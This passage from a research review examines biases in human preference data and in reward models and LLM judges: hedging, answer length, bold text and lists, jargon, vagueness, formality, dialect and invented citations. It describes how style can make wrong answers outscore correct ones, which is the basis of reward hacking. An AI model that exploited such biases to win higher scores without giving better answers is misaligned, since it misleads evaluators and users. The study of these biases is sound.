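In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) identified features from the data instead of testing one they already suspected, as studies that count hedges do. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few active features, then learned 32 recurring kinds of difference per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair.

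For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and described how the answers differed. A second model checked the description against up to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept only descriptions that significantly matched the feature's values. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's predicted chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025), also extracts written principles from preference data, but by prompting a language model. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their method.

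Several features resemble parts of cautious institutional prose.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, with disclaimers or hypotheticals | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Uncertainty in place of an answer | −10 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
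| PRISM | Neutral, informational tone without personal opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions in place of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Answer depends on personal circumstances | +1 |

Raters in three datasets disliked noncommittal answers, but the descriptions of those answers combine hedging with failing to answer. Raters may not penalize hedged replies that do answer the question. In Community Alignment, by contrast, raters had almost no objection to answers that depended on the user's circumstances, which is a reasonable qualification for a question about travel or careers.

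Formality has no consistent effect. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and they liked a formal tone that avoided partisan language but disliked answers that withheld an opinion. Movva and colleagues used a language model to measure the same features across datasets. They found that Arena users strongly favored an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it, which was the largest effect in that dataset. In the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a "formal, impersonal, bureaucratic tone" was associated with a gain of 5 points. This feature is the closest match to institutional prose, but its effect is probably noise, because nine of the dataset's 16 features had larger effects and only seven were statistically significant.

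All of these effects are correlations. Movva and colleagues removed most questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate raters' choices. That makes stylistic preferences easier to see, but the results can't show whether people prefer a well-written wrong answer to a plain correct one. The features recovered 93% of a reward model's improvement over chance on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where much of what influenced raters remains unexplained.

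Substituting LLM judges for people in such studies would be risky. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three LLM judges favored answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility or "embracing uncertainty", while people leaned the other way. The contrast between these answers concerns their advice as much as their wording, so people can dislike hedges and still welcome advice about living with uncertainty.

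### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also favor text simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research, which has found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. They write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

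r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a language model without preference training gives to the answer, and ε is noise. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

The main test in *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the more predictable one tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α, the strength of this effect, was 0.57 ± 0.07 when one language model measured predictability and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

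Answers with equal correctness ratings may not be equally correct, especially if HelpSteer's raters missed errors in assertive answers, as Hosking's crowdworkers did. Helpfulness also depends on more than correctness, and an incoherent answer is both hard to predict and deserving of a low helpfulness rating. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls at both extremes of predictability, and that human writing isn't usually the most predictable text. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect real differences in quality.

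If typicality bias is real, it could help explain why vague or formulaic answers do well. A stock phrase such as "a number of factors" is easier to predict than a specific figure such as one nanometer in a billion years. But the plain sentence "Glass is a solid" is also predictable, so typicality could favor institutional prose in some contexts and plain speech in others. The HelpSteer test didn't measure formality or vagueness.

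### Expertise and time

Crowdworkers have little time to check claims. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In the main experiment, crowdworkers had to check each answer for seven kinds of error. The instructions also told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, which would be hard to do thoroughly in that time.

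The researchers found far more errors than the crowdworkers did, but the two groups differed in knowledge, time and motivation, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with better incentives, and Zhou and colleagues suggest teaching raters about their bias against uncertainty, but neither team tested its suggestion.

Movva and colleagues found that some preferences in Community Alignment vary significantly with education, including the preference for concrete, practical suggestions, but preferences about hedging and formality weren't among them. Education also isn't the same as expertise in the subject of a question, so it's still unclear whether experts are less swayed by style when they choose between answers.

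In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, checking answers for errors made people's overall scores track errors more closely. Checking first might make labels more accurate, but it could also carry a mistake into the overall score. Someone who has just wrongly judged an assertive answer to be free of errors has an additional reason to score it highly.

Accountability may also matter. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) compared people's preferences for answers with and without labels marking statements as true or false. When participants had to take responsibility for their choice, their preferences were split almost evenly. The speed of a reply could also affect votes. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing language models, warns that people may perceive faster answers as more fluent or reliable.

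### Asking about correctness or preference

Whether people penalize a hedge may depend on what they are asked to judge. In the human comparison for EMBER, a benchmark of how judges respond to expressions of confidence, raters who judged only correctness largely ignored hedges. Someone who knows that glass is a solid can mark "I'm not sure, but I think glass is a solid" as correct and still prefer "Glass is a solid." These judgments are consistent because the hedge leaves the claim unchanged but makes the answer less useful to a reader who wants to know.

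The results from Hosking and colleagues complicate this explanation. Their crowdworkers were also judging factual errors, yet they reported more of them in cautious answers. Some of the difference may arise because the instruction to be cautious changed whole answers. Raters' knowledge may explain more of it, since a rater who can't judge an answer from their own knowledge may take a hedge as a sign that it is wrong.

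If people's dislike of hedges affects their choices, a reward model will learn it. Penalizing hedges in correct answers is compatible with the ranking proposed by Fein and colleagues, but hedging should not lower the score of a wrong answer. A rater who knows that glass is a solid might prefer "I'm not sure, but I think glass is a liquid" to the same claim without the hedge, because the hedge at least warns the reader. A rater who believes that glass is a liquid would probably prefer the confident version. The dataset counts and the extracted features both combine right and wrong answers, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

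## Do reward models favor long and heavily formatted answers?

A mild tendency in people's choices can become a strong one in the reward model that learns from them. Length is the best-documented case. Reward models from 2023 clearly gave longer answers higher scores, but several newer ones penalize padding, at least in mathematics. The preference for bold type and lists looks more consistent, although most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier.

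### How a small imbalance becomes a strong preference

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model to score 4,000 answers from a language model, and longer answers tended to get higher rewards. The reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices between more and less helpful or harmless answers. The paper treats length as a confounder because length can accompany qualities people want in an answer and can also sway raters directly. It's not possible to tell from the labels which of these happened.

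In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared the imbalance in three datasets with the behavior of reward models trained on them. They measured how length correlated with reward among eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain the correlation.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer chosen | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
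|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People comparing long answers to questions | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical questions | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Prompts designed to produce a better and a worse answer | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

In WebGPT, the longer answer was preferred only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward correlated strongly with length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the reward as amplifying this slight imbalance and attributes such biases to both the data and the learning process.

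Part of the explanation is that a correlation depends on what else the reward model has learned. Suppose the reward is bL + Q, where L is length in standard deviations and Q is everything else the model has learned, with standard deviation s. If L and Q are independent,

correlation = b / √(b² + s²)

If length were all that mattered, a 55.7% win rate for the longer answer would correspond to a Bradley–Terry bonus b of about 0.23. With b = 0.23, the correlation is 0.22 when s = 1 and 0.72 when s = 0.22. Both models reward length equally, but the second has learned little else. This fits the table, where WebGPT has the mildest imbalance, the strongest correlation and the least accurate reward model.

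Singhal and colleagues also tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which suggests that the model had trouble learning from them. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, have a disproportionate effect on training. Length imbalance can't be the only cause, because the correlation in RLCD was still 0.62 after they balanced the lengths. Policies trained on the original rewards wrote longer answers.

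None of these correlations controls for accuracy, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that annotators favor the longer answer for some prompts. It also cites a finding about the checklists that some developers now use instead of a reward model. Criteria that an answer meets by including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. Criteria that an answer meets by leaving something out showed no such relationship with length. A checklist can therefore favor longer answers even if none of its items mentions length.

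### Padding a correct answer

Fein and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems to vary the length of a solution without changing whether it was correct. They had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one wrong solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times longer with the same answer, which raised the average to 477 words.

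Five reward models scored all three versions. The table shows how often each one scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
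| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. Its 83.7% therefore reflects length bias, not mathematical ability. DeBERTa would probably have favored wrong solutions too if Fein and colleagues had padded them.

The other four models moved in the opposite direction. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% when it was padded. Fein and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection, noting that these models' developers curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. Alternatively, the small model may have introduced mistakes or confusing steps as it padded the solutions, which would justify some of the lower scores.

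The general claim that reward models favor long answers is therefore out of date, but the mathematics results don't show that newer models penalize length on every kind of prompt. On RewardBench 2, which covers several kinds of prompt, reward still rose with length for all five models. The correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others.

Those correlations pool answers to different prompts. If some prompts get answers that are both longer and better, reward and length will be correlated even if length doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt scores highest. Fein and colleagues also had the models score 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The average size of the correlation was 0.32 when they pooled the prompts but only 0.10 within prompts. The within-prompt correlation ranged from −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B to 0.17 for DeBERTa.

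These correlations are much weaker than the within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. Better reward models can't fully explain the difference, since DeBERTa's correlation is also low here despite its strong bias in mathematics. The choice of prompts and of the policy that answers them must also matter.

### Bold type, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, first counted formatting in existing preference data. In nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the answers people chose contained bold text, against 4.5% of those they rejected. Lists appeared in 38.8% of chosen answers and 31.7% of rejected ones. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, 42.8% of chosen answers contained bold text, against 16.8% of rejected ones. These counts can't separate the effect of formatting from that of quality,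 because stronger models may also use more formatting.

For each kind of formatting, they then collected answers that used it and made copies with it removed, producing 200 pairs that differed only in that formatting. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Type | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
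| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Compares two answers directly | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model with several separate scores | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | Reward derived from a chat model | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

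Six of the seven favored bold text, which adds emphasis but no information. Most also favored lists, which is easier to defend because people tend to prefer structured answers too. The two LLM judges favored emojis, while both conventional reward models usually preferred the answer without them. Bold text and lists are common in institutional writing and emojis are not, so the formatting preferences of those two reward models favor the institutional style.

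Like skew rates, these win rates don't show how large a preference is. Zhang and colleagues report cases in which bold text and similar features led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content, but they present these as examples and don't give a rate.

The training labels seem to explain much of the variation. FsfairX favored every format tested except emojis and exclamation marks, the two that were less common among the chosen answers in its training data. Formatting also differed less between chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that formatting affects labels less when raters score specific qualities than when they give an overall preference.

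To find out how little biased data is enough to bias a reward model, they removed every example with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting. They trained a new reward model on each mixture.

| Share of added pairs | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
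|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% at most about 100. With 200 test pairs per format, the rise from 57.5% to 61.0% could be due to chance, but the rise from 51.0% to 71.5% is too large for that.

Such small numbers are enough because the answers in each added pair differ only in formatting. If the only difference is bold text, the reward model starts by giving both answers nearly equal scores, so its predicted probability that the preferred answer wins is about 50% and the loss is about 0.69. The model can lower that loss only by learning to reward bold text. In an ordinary pair, it can also use differences in content.

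The experiment's conditions made a bias easy to instill, because the remaining data had no examples in which a plain answer beat a formatted one, and an ordinary dataset would contain many. The added pairs also came from the same process as the test pairs, so a reward model could have learned to recognize traces left by removing the format as well as the format. Still, the result shows that a format can be rare in a dataset and have a large effect on the scores.

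### Other shortcuts in the training data

Length and formatting are visible in the text, but a reward model can also pick up accidents of how researchers built a dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these in PRISM and Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data, so that each preference pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. They then calculated

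memorization = average P(human choice) when the pair was in training − average P(human choice) when it was not

If the models give the human choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.4 without it, the memorization score is 0.5. The models get this pair right only because they trained on it, since models trained only on other pairs favor the answer the human rejected.

In PRISM, the highest scores went to pairs in which the person had chosen a brief answer, sometimes a single word. The pairs that the models got right whether or not they had seen them tended to have long, neutral answers that fully complied with the request. The models had learned to favor long, neutral answers in general and had to memorize the exceptions. These long, neutral answers share some features with institutional prose, but an answer that fully complies with a request is not evasive.

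In PRISM, which has answers from 21 language models, scores depended even more on which model wrote the answer. The reward models never saw the names, but they could distinguish the models by their writing. They gave higher scores to answers from models that people had generally preferred, and they did badly on unseen pairs in which a usually unpopular model had won. A phrase typical of a popular model could therefore raise even a bad answer's score.

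Community Alignment has no such differences, because the answers to each prompt come from the same model. On this dataset, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues think the models memorized an artifact of data collection. This group may also want different things from an answer, in which case the models failed to learn a real preference.

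The reward models in this study had only about a billion parameters, though a reduced version of the study with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results are associations, and each estimate for unseen pairs is based on only five models.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether the five reward models from their length experiment favor text that resembles a particular language model's writing. They estimated resemblance by measuring how much more predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model than to nine others. All five reward models tended to score answers higher when they resembled the writing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The average correlation across all ten language models was only about 0.1 in magnitude. The analysis didn't control for quality, so some of the preference for Qwen-like text may reflect better answers.

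### Accuracy when the wrong answer is longer

RM-Bench's hard setting tests whether a preference for length or formatting overrides correctness, by making the wrong answer the longer or more heavily formatted one. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026 on a widely used open dataset was right in 87.6% of easy comparisons, 70.6% of normal ones, where the styles match, and 42.4% of hard ones. Style therefore reversed many of its correct rankings. Scale alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Liu and colleagues' original tests, Nemotron-340B-Reward averaged 69.5% over the three settings, slightly less than the best reward model with 8 billion parameters.

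The September 2026 *BiasReducer* paper breaks down results for its five uncorrected models by subject. The first five columns of figures cover the hard setting of RM-Bench, and the last covers Arena-StyleConflict, a new test built from people's votes.

| Reward model | Chat | Code | Math | Safety | RM-Bench-Hard overall | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 31.5% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 22.9% |
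| GRM-3B | 32.6% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 93.7% | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% | 79.1% | 44.6% | 20.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 19.1% | 24.9% | 66.8% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM-8B | 30.5% | 32.3% | 31.4% | 89.9% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| **Average** | 26.1% | 32.4% | 40.9% | 84.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% |

The overall average of 52.5% overstates how well the models judge accuracy. It counts every prompt equally, and a third of the prompts are about safety, where a strong preference for refusing harmful requests can outweigh style. RM-Bench's official scoring gives the four subjects equal weight, which would lower the average to 46.0%, about the same as the best model's 46.6% in 2024. For chat, code and mathematics alone, the average is 33.1%, so the models preferred the more elaborate wrong answer about two times out of three.

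Four of these five models date from 2024, so the averages are weak evidence about the best reward models now in use. The fifth, Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, was the most accurate overall, but it was right in only about half of the hard mathematics comparisons, even though related models penalized padding in the experiment by Fein and colleagues.

The two tests add length in different ways, which may explain their different results. Fein and colleagues added words to a complete solution, while RM-Bench's concise answers are summaries of longer ones. A reward model could lower its score for padding and still score a detailed solution above a summary. The length gap is especially large in chat, where concise answers average 40 tokens and detailed wrong ones about 400. Some of the preference for the wrong answer may therefore come from the extra correct information around its errors.

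Arena-StyleConflict tests whether reward models agree with people who preferred the shorter of two answers. Liu and colleagues built it from English Arena conversations with a single prompt, no code and a clear winner. They sampled 1,000 pairs in which the person had voted for the shorter answer and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. On average, the reward models agreed with the vote in 32.8% of these pairs. The benchmark doesn't measure correctness, because nobody checked which answer was accurate.

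The selection also makes a low score hard to interpret. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would score 0%, even if most Arena voters preferred longer answers overall. A reward model could also be marked wrong for correctly predicting the majority's preference on a given pair. If 65% of users would prefer the longer of two answers, there is a 35% chance that the voter chose the shorter one, which would make the pair eligible for the test.

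The results for individual models confirm that a reward model can be accurate without agreeing with people, and the reverse. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B has the highest overall score on RM-Bench-Hard and the second-lowest on Arena-StyleConflict. InternLM2-7B agrees with Arena voters most often, but in RM-Bench's chat comparisons it chooses the longer or more formatted wrong answer about four times out of five.

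## Do reward models favor formal, technical and vague wording?

Wording is harder to isolate than length or bold type, because changing an answer's words often changes its content. In the main experiment, reward models chose vague answers more often than people did. They chose technical wording about half the time, although people usually rejected it. Few studies have tested formal wording directly. Invented citations mislead some LLM judges badly but have little effect on the newest reward models.

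### Technical and vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, structure, technical jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user). They gave 100 rewritten pairs for each feature to four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and compared the results with people's choices.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed in only 12.6% of the pairs about structure, which people liked too, but in more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness.

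Reward models were close to indifferent to jargon, choosing the technical version 47.5% of the time. People chose it only 20.9% of the time (19 of the 91 pairs that had a clear majority). The reward models did no better than chance at identifying the few pairs in which people preferred the jargon.

The reward models moderately preferred vague wording, choosing the vague version about 61% of the time. The LLM judges also chose it much more often than people did. The winning answer about clarification questions, the one with labels such as "Data Utilization", concludes that "the exploration continues to evolve, touching upon a wide range of methodologies". People preferred the answer that names particular language models and explains how to train them on ambiguous dialogues.

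The training data may explain why reward models tolerate jargon that people dislike. All four models were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs and found that when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was labeled the better one 54.4% of the time. Technical terms may accompany better answers in ordinary data, since an expert needs them to answer a technical question. In the rewritten pairs, the terms no longer came with a better answer, but the reward models still rewarded them somewhat.

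On average across the five features, the presence of a feature correlated +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation explained, about 13% and 1%. The averages combine very different features, though. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, so structure probably contributes much of the +0.36. That average therefore doesn't measure how much they favor jargon or vagueness.

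### Vagueness or breadth?

Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the vague version of each answer seem comprehensive by mentioning many related topics without going into detail. For the specific version, they asked it to explain the most relevant aspect in depth at about the same length. The reward models may therefore have favored the breadth of the vague answers rather than their lack of detail.

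A test of the opposite feature fits this explanation. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduced JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark built from pairs in which people had preferred one answer. For most biases, a language model removes a feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. The benchmark then measures

bias sensitivity rate = correct choices that become wrong / all originally correct choices

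One of the features is concreteness, which means specific details such as figures and technical terms. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, reversed 18.3% of its correct choices when concreteness was moved from the better answer to the worse one. Rewriting can reverse some choices by accident, but across all the biases in the benchmark, this model went from right to wrong 499 times and from wrong to right 230 times.

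Perhaps reward models favor whatever makes an answer look informative, whether that is a long list of topics or a precise figure. That would explain why broad answers can score higher than deep ones in one experiment, while answers with misplaced details score higher in another. Testing this would require varying the number of topics and the amount of detail separately.

The vagueness and jargon results have other limits. All four reward models were trained on the same collection, so their shared preferences could be peculiar to it. The samples are small, and some of GPT-4o's jargon is denser than most institutional prose. In one example, "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis". The instructions called for text suited to "a technically proficient audience", but the raters came from an online panel and weren't selected for technical knowledge. Experts might have minded the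 jargon less.

Three of the researchers rated the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise. They knew the purpose of the study and could probably recognize the vague versions. The study also collected preferences without checking facts, so it can't show how often vague wording would cause a wrong answer to rank above a right one.

### Formal and casual wording

Formality is difficult to test because common definitions include other features. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026), which is about rewriting casual sentences as formal ones, counts a sentence as formal if it contains hedging phrases, passive voice or nominalizations (nouns made from verbs, such as "classification"). It counts slang, emojis, non-standard spelling and grammatical errors as informal. Under this definition, a reward model could appear to penalize formality because it penalizes hedges, or to reward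 formality because it penalizes typos. Neither result would show whether the model scores formal word choices, such as "ambient temperature" instead of "room temperature", higher.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) uses a narrower measure with six components, including the share of words with Latin roots and average word length. These come closer to what most readers would call formal writing, but they also make a text harder to read.

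In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing reward models directly. They had GPT-4o answer 24 questions about values, on subjects such as family and religion, from different stances. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers to be long or concise, easy or hard to read, confident or unconfident, and warm or cold. Two reward models and four LLM judges, given no information about the user, chose between answers that took the same stance in opposite styles.

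The models generally leaned toward the cold, formal versions and the harder-to-read ones, although Ghate and colleagues describe these preferences as significant for only some models. They suggest that the preferences may come from the professional register of the data used to train language models to follow instructions.

This test doesn't separate formality from coldness, so it can't show how a reward model would score an answer that is both formal and kind, like a good letter of condolence. The questions also have no correct answers, so the test can't show whether a preference for formality would make a false answer score higher than a correct one.

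People may share this preference on the questions used here, which came from PRISM. Movva and colleagues found that people in that dataset liked a neutral, formal tone without partisan language. A reward model that favors formal answers to questions about abortion might therefore accurately predict people's choices, but the same preference would be a mistake on Arena, where users favor informality.

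*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) uses a stricter design to test AI systems that review research papers. A language model rewrites a paper's ordinary prose in a more formal technical register or a plainer one, with instructions to preserve the formulas, datasets and results. This method would be a good test of a reward model if it were applied to answers known to be right or wrong. However, the instructions for the formal version also ask for more precise wording, so a higher score for that version could be due to precision rather than formality.

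### Dialect

Researchers have studied dialect more thoroughly than formality. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 benchmark pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and automatically translated the prompts and answers into this dialect. Some translation rules change grammar, and others change spelling to reflect pronunciation.

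All 17 reward models became less accurate at identifying the preferred answer, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model correctly favored a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" After translation, the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and the model gave the higher score to an answer that revealed a PIN.

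The reward models also favored answers in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training a policy on these scores would reward it for answering in mainstream English regardless of how the user wrote.

Some of the penalty may be for awkward translation. In an earlier study, speakers rated the naturalness of texts produced by the spelling rules at only 3.01 out of 5. One translated answer contains "uploat" for "upload". Reward models penalize typos, so they might penalize such spellings in any dialect.

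Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs written or transcribed by people, mostly from social media. On these pairs, six reward models significantly favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language and two showed no significant preference. Reward models normally score responses to prompts, but these texts had no prompts. The human-written pairs therefore have a less realistic format than the translated pairs, but they avoid the translated pairs' unnatural language.

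*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that the direction of the bias depends on the task. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a question in mainstream English and in African American Language. The table shows the average difference in reward, where a positive number means mainstream English scored higher.

| Task | Difference in reward |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
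| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All four effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the question changed, so the effects measure how reward models respond to the user's dialect, not to the wording of an answer.

In another experiment, Yang gave the reward models single words and word fragments as replies to a question about the greatest thing ever. Replies found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is evidence that the models don't simply penalize casual vocabulary. But none of these replies makes sense as an answer, and the same models didn't consistently favor dialect in full questions.

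Dialect is only indirect evidence about formality. Speakers can use African American Language in a sermon or a joke, and mainstream English can be very casual. Mire and colleagues suggest that a reward model may be less accurate on a dialect partly because its training data contains little of it. Casual mainstream English is much more common in such data, so a reward model could handle a dialect badly without preferring either formal or casual wording.

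### Citations and institutional references

An invented citation can make a false claim look well supported. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three LLM judges on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed around popular misconceptions. They had a language model add fake studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and make the right ones more casual. One question asks what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The wrong answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as documenting that phones die, while the right one is that nothing in particular happens.

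Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is no better than guessing. Yin and colleagues give no results for the unaltered answers, so some of the errors could be due to ignorance. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because the same judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% on a companion test that also used TruthfulQA. In that test, the wrong answers sounded certain but cited no sources, and the right answers were hedged.

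The authority test comes close to comparing wrong answers in institutional prose with correct answers in casual prose, so it can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the jargon or the correct answers' casual tone. One correct answer, about vaccines and autism, ends with "not totally sure though".

A citation is also more than a matter of style, because the 2021 paper would be evidence if it existed. A judge that can't look it up has some reason to take it seriously, but a careful judge would still weigh it against what it has already learned about phones.

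JudgeBiasBench includes reward models and finds much smaller effects. The table shows the share of correct choices that became wrong when the worse answer gained authority cues, such as citations, and the better one lost them. The last column shows this share for attractive formatting instead.

| Model | Type | Authority | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 3.1% | 22.1% |
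| o4-mini | LLM judge | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM judge | 28.2% | 41.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 3.5% | 22.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 6.6% | 46.8% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 12.4% | 50.2% |

The two newest reward models reversed 3.5% and 3.6% of their originally correct choices, which is about 11 out of just over 300 for each model. Rewriting alone could cause that many reversals. Formatting had a larger effect than authority on every model in the table.

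The two tests probably give such different results because of their materials. TruthfulQA answers are often a single sentence, so a citation can be the only visible support for a claim. JudgeBiasBench uses ordinary chat answers, in which a citation is a smaller part of the content. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also discarded pairs if Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer preferred the better answer after the rewriting, which left 380 of the 500 authority pairs. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed the quality, but it may also have removed those most likely to mislead other judges, so the rates may understate the problem.

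Both tests focus on citations and other explicit references. Institutional prose often appeals to authority without naming a source, with phrases such as "experts agree", and a reward model could respond differently to these.

### Resemblance to a language model's style

A reward model could also favor formal wording because it resembles the writing of particular language models. When given no context, the models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* wrote in a register close to their news and school writing, and used more hedges than in the other contexts. Their default style therefore has two of the main features of cautious institutional prose, although this doesn't show whether reward models, earlier training or both produced that style.

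Fein and colleagues found only small correlations between reward and resemblance to a language model's style. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the answers rank. The strongest, at 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, account for 4% to 16%. The results remained significant when the researchers changed the set of language models used for comparison and how they adjusted for answer length.

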